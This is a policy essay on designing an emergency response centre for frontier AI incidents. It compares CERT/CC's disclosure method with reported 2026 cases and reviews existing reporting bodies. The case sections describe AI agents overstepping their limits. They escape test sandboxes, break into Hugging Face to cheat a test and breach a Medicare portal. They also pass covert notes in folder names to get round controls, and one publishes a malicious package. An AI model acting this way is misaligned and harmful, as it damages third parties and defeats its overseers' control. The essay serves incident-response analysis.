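# Designing an emergency response centre for frontier AI incidents

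## What CERT/CC does, and what makes an AI incident different

An emergency response centre for frontier AI incidents would be a standing body that takes reports of serious problems with the most capable AI models, investigates them, and coordinates or directs efforts to contain them. The usual model for such a body is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) in Pittsburgh, which has handled computer security problems since 1988. CERT/CC built its method around software flaws, so the method fits AI incidents that are software flaws better than those that are not.

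### From the Morris worm to a standing team

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a self-copying program, onto the Internet, which then linked about 60,000 computers. The worm exploited flaws in two common programs, guessed passwords, and spread between machines configured to trust one another. Accounts usually say it infected 6,000 computers, but that number is uncertain. According to GAO (1989), the auditing office of the US Congress, it reportedly came from taking an MIT estimate that a tenth of the machines there were infected and extrapolating it to the whole network; a Harvard researcher who polled users put the total between 1,000 and 3,000. Programmers at Berkeley posted repairs for both flaws within two days, but distributing them was harder. Users did not know whom to report the worm to, one national laboratory received conflicting fixes,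 and many sites disconnected from the network, which blocked both the worm and the repairs. A warning from Harvard took 26 hours to reach MIT, three miles away.

For 72 hours, two officials at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, answered queries and passed fixes around. One of them, William Scherlis, told Communications of the ACM that they then wrote to the agency's head recommending a round-the-clock team. According to Claims Journal (2015), on 14 November DARPA's deputy director for research ran into the head of the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, and the two agreed to start the team at the institute. The team had a core of five people and more than 100 outside specialists on call. When DARPA (1988) announced the team in December, it said the outside specialists were needed because computers and networks differed so much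 that no single organisation could keep all the necessary expertise in-house.

### An ordinary case

Suppose a researcher finds that a specially built message lets its sender take over a widely used mail server, and she reports it through CERT/CC's form. Analysts check whether she is right and decide whether to take the case. CERT/CC says it turns away some valid reports because the flaw is minor or staff are short of time. If the analysts accept the case, they contact the vendor (the firm that makes the software) in confidence and plan to publish, typically 45 days after first trying to reach the vendor.

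The vendor writes a patch, a change to the program that closes the hole, and CERT/CC helps develop and test it if necessary. CERT/CC also helps notify any other firms that have built the same code into their products, and where possible they receive the patch before the public learns of the flaw. The flaw gets a number in CVE, a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. A week or two before the agreed publication date, the vendor and the researcher read a draft of the advisory. On the day, CERT/CC publishes the advisory with directions for getting the patch, and users install it. Telling the vendor about a flaw first and the public later, on an agreed date, is called coordinated disclosure.

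CERT/CC normally keeps to the publication date even if no patch is ready. *CERT will publicize all new security vulnerabilities within 45 days* (Menke, 2000) reported the introduction of this rule, and CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still contains it. The policy's justification is that, without responsible disclosure, researchers often feel they have to publish a flaw themselves to force the vendor to act. CERT/CC moves the date forward when attackers are already using the flaw, and back when the repair means changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system. If a vendor never answers, CERT/CC sends a reminder and publishes anyway. The researcher may go public at any time.

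### Five choices and four assumptions

This procedure rests on five design choices. CERT/CC is hosted by a neutral research institute that does not compete with the vendors. Reporting is voluntary. CERT/CC cannot command anyone; GAO observed in 1989 that it could make recommendations, and that its officials knew they would have to earn the credibility to have them followed. Reports stay confidential before publication. Finally, there is a single place to report incidents at any hour of any day, as Bridge's *CERT* (1990), an article in the institute's own magazine, describes.

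The choices support one another. Scherlis wanted a "safe focal point" where institutions could share things that they would not make public. A university takes much less risk in reporting a break-in to a body that can only advise than to one that can punish. The confidentiality has limits. Before publication, CERT/CC's policy allows it to inform anyone it trusts who can contribute to a solution, including vendors, outside experts, threatened infrastructure sites and its own sponsors. The open line had another purpose besides speed. In its *Summary Report of the Executive After Action Assessment Team* (1988), the Department of Defense wanted a national centre that could also authenticate the source of a fix, which matters when anxious administrators are installing any fix they receive.

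The method also takes four things for granted:

1. Someone can describe the flaw well enough for others to recognise it.
2. A vendor owns the flawed product and can change it.
3. The vendor can distribute a fix.
4. Users will install the fix.

Ordinary software has never met all four perfectly. GAO found that several vendors had reportedly still not supplied patches for the two holes more than a month after the worm. Officials at one large vendor explained that a single fix required about 12 patches, one for each combination of machine and system version. Later in 1988, intruders broke into several sites through another flaw, for which Berkeley had sent out a patch in October. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory was still waiting for a different vendor's version. Staff at Mitre, a research corporation, had patched many computers but not the one that the intruders entered. Patching has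 improved where software runs on the vendor's own servers, because the vendor can repair it for most customers at once. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) contrasts this with programs that customers must update themselves, where a lag remains. The method can still work when patches are quite slow.

### What counts as a frontier AI incident

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Its weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it. Some developers keep their weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish them as open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent.

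An agent is an AI model with tools and the freedom to carry out many steps on its own. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes in its definition the ability to adapt along the way, act on the web and delegate tasks to other agents, with little or no human oversight.

An Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC) is a membership body through which firms exchange information about threats. It serves its members, whereas CERT/CC accepts reports from anyone and usually ends by informing the public. An AI safety or security institute, such as the UK's AISI or the US CAISI, is a government body that tests advanced models.

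A frontier AI incident is an event in which a frontier model causes serious harm or comes close to it, or in which people lose control over the model or its safeguards. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses "incident" more narrowly in one respect, only for events that have already resulted in harm, loss or a breach of policy, and uses "hazard" for conditions that may lead to an incident. A response centre has good reason to count near misses, because a report made after a dangerous model has spread may come too late to be of much use.

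Such incidents fall into three kinds: flaws in the ordinary software around a model, capability leaks, and agents acting outside their instructions. In a capability leak, a dangerous ability spreads beyond the people who should have it, through stolen or published weights or through a jailbreak. The four assumptions hold to very different degrees across the three kinds, and the two routes to a capability leak need separate columns.

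| Assumption | Flaw in surrounding software | Leak through weights | Leak through a jailbreak | Agent outside its instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone can describe the flaw | Holds | Fails: the model may have no flaw | Holds for one input, not for the weakness behind it | Doubtful, at least early on |
| A vendor owns it | Holds | Fails: the maker does not control the copies | Holds for one model, fails when many share the weakness | Divided among several parties |
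| The vendor can distribute a fix | Holds | Fails | Holds in part | Holds for software holes, not for the agent's behaviour |
| Users will install it | Holds, with delays | Fails: misusers have no reason to | Holds on the developer's servers | Depends on who runs the agent |

### Flaws in the surrounding software

An AI model runs alongside other software, such as login pages, programs that pass requests back and forth, and tools for opening files or websites. A bug in this software that let one customer read another's conversations would be routine work for CERT/CC. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of 264 AI vendors' disclosure policies, describes the view that AI vulnerabilities need no special treatment as long as they break a traditional security goal, for instance by letting an attacker run code on a company's machines. The study also found that 36%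 of the vendors had no channel for receiving reports. Carnegie Mellon University has already announced a sister team to CERT/CC for AI, in *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team*, and directed reports to CERT/CC's own form.

### Capability leaks

Suppose that thieves copy the weights of a model that is good at breaking into computers, or that a developer publishes the weights before anyone has noticed what the model can do. An analyst may find no bug, because the model works as its developer built it. The developer still legally owns the model but cannot change a copy on someone else's disk. Published weights come with "no undo button", as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) puts it, because people can copy and share them indefinitely. The developer can release a safer version, but those who want the dangerous one will keep it. The safeguards inside the model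 don't offer much protection either. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers removed safety training at little cost, and concludes that the removal is irreversible once the weights are public.

A developer has more room to respond when the jailbroken model runs on its own servers. It can block the offending input and close the accounts that used it, and no customer has to install anything. But it cannot easily show that a reworded input will fail. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* describes tests in which several layers of protection failed when attackers wrote prompts aimed at each filter in turn. Blocking one prompt is therefore a weaker repair than patching a vulnerability in a mail server.

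The same jailbreak may also work on models from several developers. Longpre and colleagues found that recipients of AI flaw reports do not share them with others by default, so the person who discovers a flaw has to notify each affected company separately. It seems a coordinator could fill that gap, but CERT/CC's disclosure guide describes a harder case. CERT/CC once issued a notice that all classifiers trained by gradient descent, a standard way of adjusting a model's weights, are open to inputs designed to fool them. It had no clear party to contact, because the researchers who defined the method do not run the affected products and nobody has a list of the developers who do. CERT/CC concludes that the traditional approach, which treats the vendor as the party best placed to fix a problem, may not suit at least some AI problems.

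### Agents outside their instructions

An agent that exceeds its instructions resembles the 1988 worm more than the mail-server case. Morris had not expected his program to multiply so fast. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL), he and a friend at Harvard sent out anonymous instructions for killing it, but these arrived too late because the worm had clogged the network. But the worm's code did not change, so programmers could take it apart, close the holes it used and expect it to stay out. An agent that can adapt may look for another route when one is closed.

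An agent's behaviour is also hard to write up as a flaw. It may depend on the agent's training, task and tools, and on what it encountered along the way, and it may not recur when investigators repeat the run. Responsibility can be split between the company that trained the model, the one that gave it the task and the one that owns the computers it entered. Coordinated disclosure still works for any software vulnerabilities the agent exploited, because vendors can patch them. To address the model's tendency to exploit them, the developer would have to retrain the model or restrict its use. In the meantime, someone has to stop the agent, which requires access to the machines it runs on.

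### When there is nothing to patch

A no-patch incident is one that the developer cannot end by distributing a software fix. Leaked weights are the clearest case, and jailbreaks and misbehaving agents can come close. Such incidents cast doubt on two of CERT/CC's design choices in particular.

CERT/CC's promise of confidentiality followed by publication is harder to apply to AI incidents. GAO noted that even with ordinary software, releasing a fix reveals the hole and starts a race between intruders and system managers. Those managers can at least install the fix, whereas an advisory explaining a working jailbreak would reveal the method without giving the public anything to install. A 45-day publication deadline can hardly make a developer produce a patch that does not exist. Potential victims may still need a warning, so the centre would have to decide case by case what to disclose and to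 whom.

The other is the lack of power to give orders. When CERT/CC asks a vendor for a patch, the vendor's customers want it too. But withdrawing a model would reduce the developer's revenue and upset many of its customers. A developer might agree to do so in a crisis, but the centre could not count on it. CERT/CC has asked for more than a patch before. In 2004 it responded to a flaw in the most popular web browser by advising people to use a different one. The advice was controversial, and nobody had to follow it.

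## How the AI incidents of 2026 were found and reported

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each acknowledged that their models had got into other organisations' computers during the companies' own tests. The developers largely decided for themselves whom to tell and when. The last column of the table shows the time from the start of the event to the day the developer told the affected party. The Medicare dates are in Australian time.

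| Case | Event | Who noticed, and when | Developer told the affected party | Public learned | Event to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, within days; OpenAI, 20 July | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | 9 days |
| OpenAI agent, Medicare portal | 19 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | 83 days |
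| Anthropic models, three organisations | April onwards | Anthropic, 24 July | 27 July | 30 July | Three to four months for the earliest |
| Google's Gemini model, three companies | May | – | – | September | – |

### Hugging Face

In early July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. The agents worked in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet, and OpenAI had disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. According to OpenAI's August technical report, from 8 July the agents reached the internet by exploiting the service that supplied them with software packages. They inferred that Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, might hold material that would help them pass the test. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into its production systems. Hugging Face's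 timeline, quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, also describes the intrusion as an attempt to cheat the test.

Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the break-in quickly. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that the company's monitoring had flagged the break-in earlier that week and that the company had reported it to law enforcement. Staff could tell that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but not which model it used. They had more than 17,000 recorded events to go through. When they tried to use commercial AI models for this, the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the staff switched to an open-weight model on their own machines.

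On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. Two days later a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity linked to an ExploitGym run. On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, and its investigators had also found the same storage account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as how OpenAI discovered that it was responsible.

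A response centre could have shortened the four days between Hugging Face's disclosure and the match. If Hugging Face already had the server name and the storage account on 16 July, a centre could have asked every large developer to search its records for them. The search would have come too late to prevent the intrusion at Hugging Face, but it might have helped OpenAI, whose tests were running on 19 July when agents took administrator control of a group of OpenAI's own servers.

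The longer delay came before the break-in, and only OpenAI could have shortened it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed several signs or failed to act on them. OpenAI dates the first to around 26 May, when an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were scanning the internal network, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July another alert showed that agents had taken administrator control of the package service. OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the routes it knew of and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, but the agents were on the internet again the next day.

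On 6 July OpenAI reported the flaw in the package service to its maker, JFrog, which could then repair it. This part of the response closely followed CERT/CC's method. But OpenAI had no comparable routine for its other discovery, that its agents were passing one another notes and credentials. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand what the message board meant. A centre would have heard about the board only if OpenAI had reported it as a near miss.

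Most of what the public knows about those earlier weeks comes from OpenAI. The company commissioned a review from two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, but Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July.

### The Medicare portal

The second break-in was less spectacular, and the warning came much more slowly. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament in November. An internal OpenAI agent was assigned to research medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Early on 19 June it got in and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

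OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of its agents' past runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which operates the portal. The email came 83 days after the breach by either country's calendar. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* gives 84 because it counts from the American date of the breach, 18 June, to the Australian date of the email.

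For roughly the first 54 of those days, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. A centre could hardly have helped, since nobody would have had anything to report to it. Better monitoring at OpenAI would have helped, and better monitoring at Services Australia might have too. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would examine why government systems had missed the breach. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email.

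The next 29 days are harder to excuse. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes a statement in which OpenAI attributed them to "validating and investigating the facts". Kwon gave the hearing much the same reason, but conceded that it would have been better to warn the agency with partial information. A centre that took preliminary reports in confidence could have given OpenAI less reason to wait. But a centre with only voluntary reporting could not have made the company write sooner to Services Australia, whose email address it already had in August.

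A further 14 days passed between the email and the public announcement, and here a centre could have done most. OpenAI had no agreed channel for warning a foreign government, and wrote to an address that Services Australia keeps for tips from the public about security problems. Staff there checked it once a day. Information Age traces what followed:

- The email arrived at 2.42 in the morning on Thursday 10 September, and nobody noticed it that day.
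- The cybersecurity team found it on Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours later.
- After the weekend the team began checking whether the vulnerability was real, and confirmed it on Tuesday 15 September.
- The Prime Minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after the email.

The wording of the email probably added to the delay. It described a "security vulnerability", the language of coordinated disclosure, so Services Australia's staff tested the flaw, began repairs and alerted executives to a potential vulnerability. Yet the email also stated that the model had read internal program files and created a file on the server. To report an intrusion that had already happened, OpenAI was using a routine designed for flaws that someone might exploit. This is consistent with Kwon's explanation to the hearing, reported in KBC's *OpenAI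 admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, that people at the company had thought of the matter as a technical situation and so wanted to contact their technical counterparts.

OpenAI's public reporting had a related weakness. On 16 September, six days after the email, it published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, together with six cases. Tom's Hardware noted that the Medicare breach did not appear to be among them. Under the framework, cases that affect a third party go on a "Slow Track", although the company says it intends to publish a first notice as soon as possible. The delay gives a server's owner time to fix the vulnerability, but the public may wait longest to learn about incidents that affect outsiders.

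The company has since reported a breach faster. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had alerted the New South Wales government to another breach within 48 hours, and that it now monitored models in real time during tests. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reported his promise that OpenAI would notify affected parties immediately and keep them updated. He also said the company would support mandatory reporting, one of the 18 recommendations that the Australian government released on 10 November, according to UA.News' *Artificial Intelligence Is Becoming a Threat to National Security* (2026).

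### What the other developers found when they looked

Anthropic began searching its own records because of OpenAI's public disclosure. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that started on Thursday 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations that day. By the next day it had found six runs in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The earliest run was in April. On Monday 27 July it notified Irregular, the outside firm whose test environments it had been using, and the affected organisations, and on 30 July it told the public. The two organisations it reached had not noticed anything, and it was still trying to contact the third.

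The models had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, not because they had broken out of a sandbox. Anthropic had told them they had no access. Their task was to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a fictional company's machines, but they attacked real ones. In one run Claude published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, and in that time it ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials Claude then obtained and used.

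Almost all of the delay in this case fell between April and 24 July, when nobody at Anthropic or Irregular knew that the test machines were online. Either firm could have found out earlier by checking the connections or reading the logs, as Anthropic acknowledges. A centre could have done little to shorten the three days between discovery and notice, which included a weekend. It would have been more useful for finding people, because it might have had a contact at the third organisation and could have helped trace the owners of the other 14 systems that ran the package.

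A centre might also have started the search sooner. Hugging Face's disclosure led to OpenAI's, which led to Anthropic's review. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI also found the Medicare breach in a review that followed the Hugging Face case. Within four weeks of 16 July, developers had discovered intrusions, some of them months old, at four more organisations. OpenAI had evidence on 5 July that its agents had seized control of a package service inside its test environment. If it had shared this with a centre, and the centre had warned other developers, Anthropic could have started looking about two weeks earlier.

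In October OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on one such search, using its own models to help review about 50 petabytes of data. By then it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving misaligned agents, according to Information Age. The four cases in the table are evidently a small part of the total.

In September Google confirmed that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test in May. A centre that accepted preliminary reports might have led to an earlier warning if Google's staff noticed early and waited to report it, but if they noticed late, only better monitoring at Google would have helped the three companies.

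### Loss of control or poor containment?

People disagree about what went wrong in the Hugging Face case. Some think OpenAI lost control of its agents. Others think it ran a hacking test with the safeguards deliberately switched off, in an environment it had failed to seal.

The second reading has considerable support. The agents' assignment was to exploit software, and they kept doing so. OpenAI had turned off the classifiers that block dangerous activity, and it says the guardrails on its public products would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's own investigation, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* draws conventional lessons from the episode, such as isolating whatever executes code and keeping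 credentials short-lived. It describes only the attacker's speed and autonomy as new.

OpenAI concluded that alignment, the effort to make a model act as its developers intend, had failed as much as security had, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the agents' actions misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

The best evidence for this comes from before the hacking test. On 8 May an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files it could not open. Nobody had asked it to hack anything, but it tried to compromise the package service to reach the files. The Medicare agent was also supposed to be doing research. There is further evidence from after OpenAI's repairs of 5 and 6 July. By 8 July agents had rebuilt their message board by writing notes into folder names, and on 9 July one found another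 way past the network controls. OpenAI says these agents had trained during the weeks when the earlier message board and internet access were available, so they may have picked up the habit then.

Anthropic considers its own three incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That is plausible for a model that believed it was in a simulation. It is less convincing for Claude Opus 4.7, which recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real. This recognition did not make it stop, though in two of the runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. A newer research model did stop, but Anthropic rightly cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

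Poor containment explains how the agents reached Hugging Face, but it does not explain the spreadsheet. This does not establish that OpenAI's products would behave the same way, since they run with filters that the test agents lacked. Even so, a response centre could make a mistake by looking only at containment. If OpenAI had reported the events of 5 July to a centre that treated them as a vulnerability in a package service, the centre could reasonably have concluded that the problem was being dealt with once JFrog had the details. But the agents were back on the internet two days later.

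## Bodies that already do part of the work

Since 2023 the US government, Carnegie Mellon University and AI companies have set up or proposed several bodies to collect information about AI incidents. Most would probably have treated OpenAI's alert of 5 July as a vulnerability in a package service, because their founders designed them to deal with software flaws and human attackers.

### AISIRT and the CISA playbook

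Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute announced the AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT), a sister team to CERT/CC, in November 2023. Anyone can report attacks on AI systems, or vulnerabilities in them, to the team. The institute leads it and draws on security and machine learning experts from across the university. The remit the university described runs from lifestyle products to national defence.

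AISIRT can analyse a problem and coordinate a repair. Its founding announcement does not give it access to a developer's models or the power to have a model withdrawn. The announcement also contains no figures for staff or expected cases, so AISIRT's output is hard to judge from outside.

In January 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published an AI playbook for an existing body, the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), which is its partnership with companies and foreign agencies. The playbook explains how partners can share information about incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems, which legal protections apply, and what CISA will do with the information. CISA calls the process voluntary, so developers can choose not to share anything. The process also depends on CISA having enough staff, and in February 2026 Cybersecurity Dive reported that the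 agency was still trying to replace staff it had lost. CISA asked partners for feedback on the playbook, but its announcement came too early to include any results.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association of frontier developers, launched in July 2023. In March 2025 all its members signed an agreement to share three kinds of information, which Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists:

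- flaws in models, including jailbreaks
- threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, for instance in biological weapons, hacking or acting autonomously

The Forum runs a confidential channel for members to exchange information and makes sure that the exchange complies with antitrust law. This helps when one jailbreak works on several companies' models. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks, for example, the Forum helped notify researchers at other member firms. But only members can use the channel, so an independent researcher has to go through one of them.

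The Forum reported in February 2026 that members had shared all three kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks, and that this had helped them make their models safer. Its *Progress Update* gives no counts and no example of a harm that the sharing prevented, so outsiders cannot verify these claims. The Forum planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. In May it published an issue brief on incident reporting and response, according to its *FMF Information Sharing*.

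OpenAI and Anthropic are both members of the agreement, which covers autonomy among other capabilities. Yet OpenAI's public disclosure of 21 July 2026 led Anthropic to search its own records, 16 days after the alert about the package service. OpenAI may have told other members something privately before then, but if so, that did not start Anthropic's search. A likely reason is that OpenAI's responders had not yet understood what they were seeing. A sharing agreement is of little help until someone at the reporting company recognises that there is something to share.

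### Two AI-ISACs

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI-ISAC, a centre for sharing information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure such as banking, energy and water. The Department of Homeland Security would set it up with the White House's cyber director and CAISI (now called CAISSI; PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). AI companies would probably use the centre to exchange information about threats such as autonomous malware and to brief the government, which could then warn infrastructure operators.

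On 3 February 2026 Nick Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity, said that a draft memo was still circulating among the agencies, that several options remained open, and that he knew of no timeline. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* adds that the government wanted to avoid duplicating what private groups already did. The centre does not appear to have opened by mid-November.

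IT-ISAC, the existing information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) for the information technology industry, thinks the government should not build a separate ISAC for AI. Its paper *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use. It says that nobody has set up an ISAC for phishing or custom malware, and that an ISAC is useful because it looks at all the threats to its members together. It adds that sector ISACs know how an attack plays out in their own industry. IT-ISAC says its members already discuss AI threats in dedicated forums, and that the government can already pass on what it knows.

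According to Cybersecurity Dive, the administration's answer is that AI security affects every sector and so needs a centre organised around the technology. The sector ISACs already exchange information through a national council, which weakens this answer. IT-ISAC has an obvious interest in the outcome, but its argument is good when applied to criminals using AI tools, because a bank needs much the same warning about a phishing campaign whether a person or a model wrote the emails.

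The argument does not apply to agents that act outside their instructions. In the Medicare case there was no attacker whose methods an ISAC could have described to its members. The useful information was what the model's developer had asked it to do, what it did instead, and whether other models might do the same. The AI companies hold that information, and a centre with them as members could collect it more easily than one for hospitals or banks. However, the centre proposed in the Action Plan was meant to share threat information, and an AI-ISAC that did only that would duplicate much of what the sector ISACs do.

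A private body already uses the name AI-ISAC. EIN Presswire's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025) announced the body, which is based at an association of information-sharing organisations in Florida. It says it monitors threats to AI and to physical and computer systems, and has security intelligence and response tools that run around the clock. The press release is promotional and describes no incident that the body has handled. The body had existed for more than three months when Andersen said in February that he wanted to get the government's version right so that industry would not create a parallel group later.

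### Gold Eagle

Gold Eagle is a federal clearinghouse for software flaws that AI models discover. It is the most developed of the government's projects and the closest to CERT/CC's work. President Trump ordered it on 2 June 2026, and the White House launched it on 14 July. The government created it because AI models had begun to find so many flaws. TechTarget's *Industry reacts to Gold Eagle vulnerability management plan* cites a report that Anthropic's Mythos model uncovered 10,000 significant vulnerabilities in one month of screening.

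The Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department manage the clearinghouse. Pieced together from Mondaq, National Law Review and CISA's August account in ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, the process runs as follows:

1. A company or researcher whose AI tool has found a possible flaw reports it to Gold Eagle. People who find flaws by traditional means continue to report them through VINCE, the web platform that CERT/CC built and has used since 2020.
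2. Gold Eagle uses frontier models to help check the reports, merge duplicates and decide which are most urgent. It also coordinates scanning, so that several teams do not search the same program for the same flaws.
3. If a report meets the requirements for coordinated disclosure, it opens a case in VINCE.
4. In VINCE, the finder and the coordinators can deal directly with the maker of the software, who writes a patch.
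5. The operators of power plants, banks and other critical systems install it. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, lists them alongside the software companies as the parties on whom the plan depends.

Mondaq's July description, *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*, reverses the first steps, with reports entering VINCE before Gold Eagle. CISA's version is probably right, because it is later and comes from an agency that runs the system. The confusion is understandable, since the White House had published very little about how the clearinghouse would work.

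Gold Eagle can't order anyone to fix anything. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) describes it as a coordination mechanism, and companies take part voluntarily. At the launch, the White House said Gold Eagle had begun to take in and rank vulnerabilities. There seem to be no published figures on how many it has processed or how many of those now have a patch.

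The administration's case rests on speed. Officials promised patching "at a speed and scale never seen before", which is hard to evaluate. The more modest argument behind it is that a clearinghouse saves software makers time by merging duplicate reports. If ten teams point similar models at the same program, its maker may otherwise have to read ten reports of one flaw. CISA says VINCE alone can't cope with the volume, and that Gold Eagle adds to existing disclosure programmes without replacing them. Andersen, by then the agency's acting director, told a security conference in August that the large number of findings called for "ruthless prioritization".

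Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) called the government's promises for Gold Eagle overblown, though they thought it could help organisations decide what to patch first. Tyler Fordham of Dark Wolf, a software services company, warned in TechTarget that raw automated alerts would exhaust the people who install patches, and that one large database of unrepaired flaws would attract foreign state hackers. Joshua Copeland, a security director at another software firm, wanted minimum standards of evidence and independent checks on each report. Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* argues that the government and most private organisations still lack basic processes for handling flaws.

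Shane Barney, a former security chief at the US immigration service, told GovCIO Media & Research that getting companies to participate could be one of the biggest challenges (*Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*). At the launch, the administration had not explained how it would keep submissions confidential, and the 2015 law that protects companies when they share threat information expires on 11 December (Riley, *National security depends on reauthorized cyber-threat sharing law*).

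CISA's August description addresses part of this, since Copeland and Fordham asked for validation and the removal of duplicates. It is not yet clear how well the software does either. The shortage of people to write and install patches is a harder problem. Faster intake does not help a vendor that patches as slowly as some did after the 1988 worm, and it may lengthen that vendor's backlog.

For frontier AI incidents, though, Gold Eagle's main limitation is its narrow scope. Reports of an attack in progress go through other channels. The flaw that OpenAI's agents found in JFrog's package service was an AI-discovered vulnerability, so OpenAI could have reported it to Gold Eagle as well as to JFrog if the clearinghouse had been open on 6 July. But Gold Eagle would not have handled the rest of the incident, in which the agents exploited the flaw to get out of their test environment.

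### The White House task force

The last body is the Super Intelligence Force, a group of advisers that President Trump formed after the summer's break-ins. It began in October by announcing that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). At its first formal meeting, in mid-October, the task force adopted a charter (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It also put Emil Michael, the Defense Department's head of technology, in charge of designing a process for developers to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials.

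The tone had changed by the task force's meeting on 12 November. Michael described progress on national reporting standards, and the group discussed how infrastructure operators could come forward without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, a Reuters report. Officials also urged agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*. IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* noted after the meeting that the administration had still not announced any mandatory reporting.

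So far, the task force is designing an intake process. It has no evident power of its own to enforce its October demand, and its public work includes no investigation. It may also lack a partner it needs, CISA, which has been absent from public discussions of the group. Experts warn in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) that without CISA, the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators.

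### Reporting a model that misbehaves

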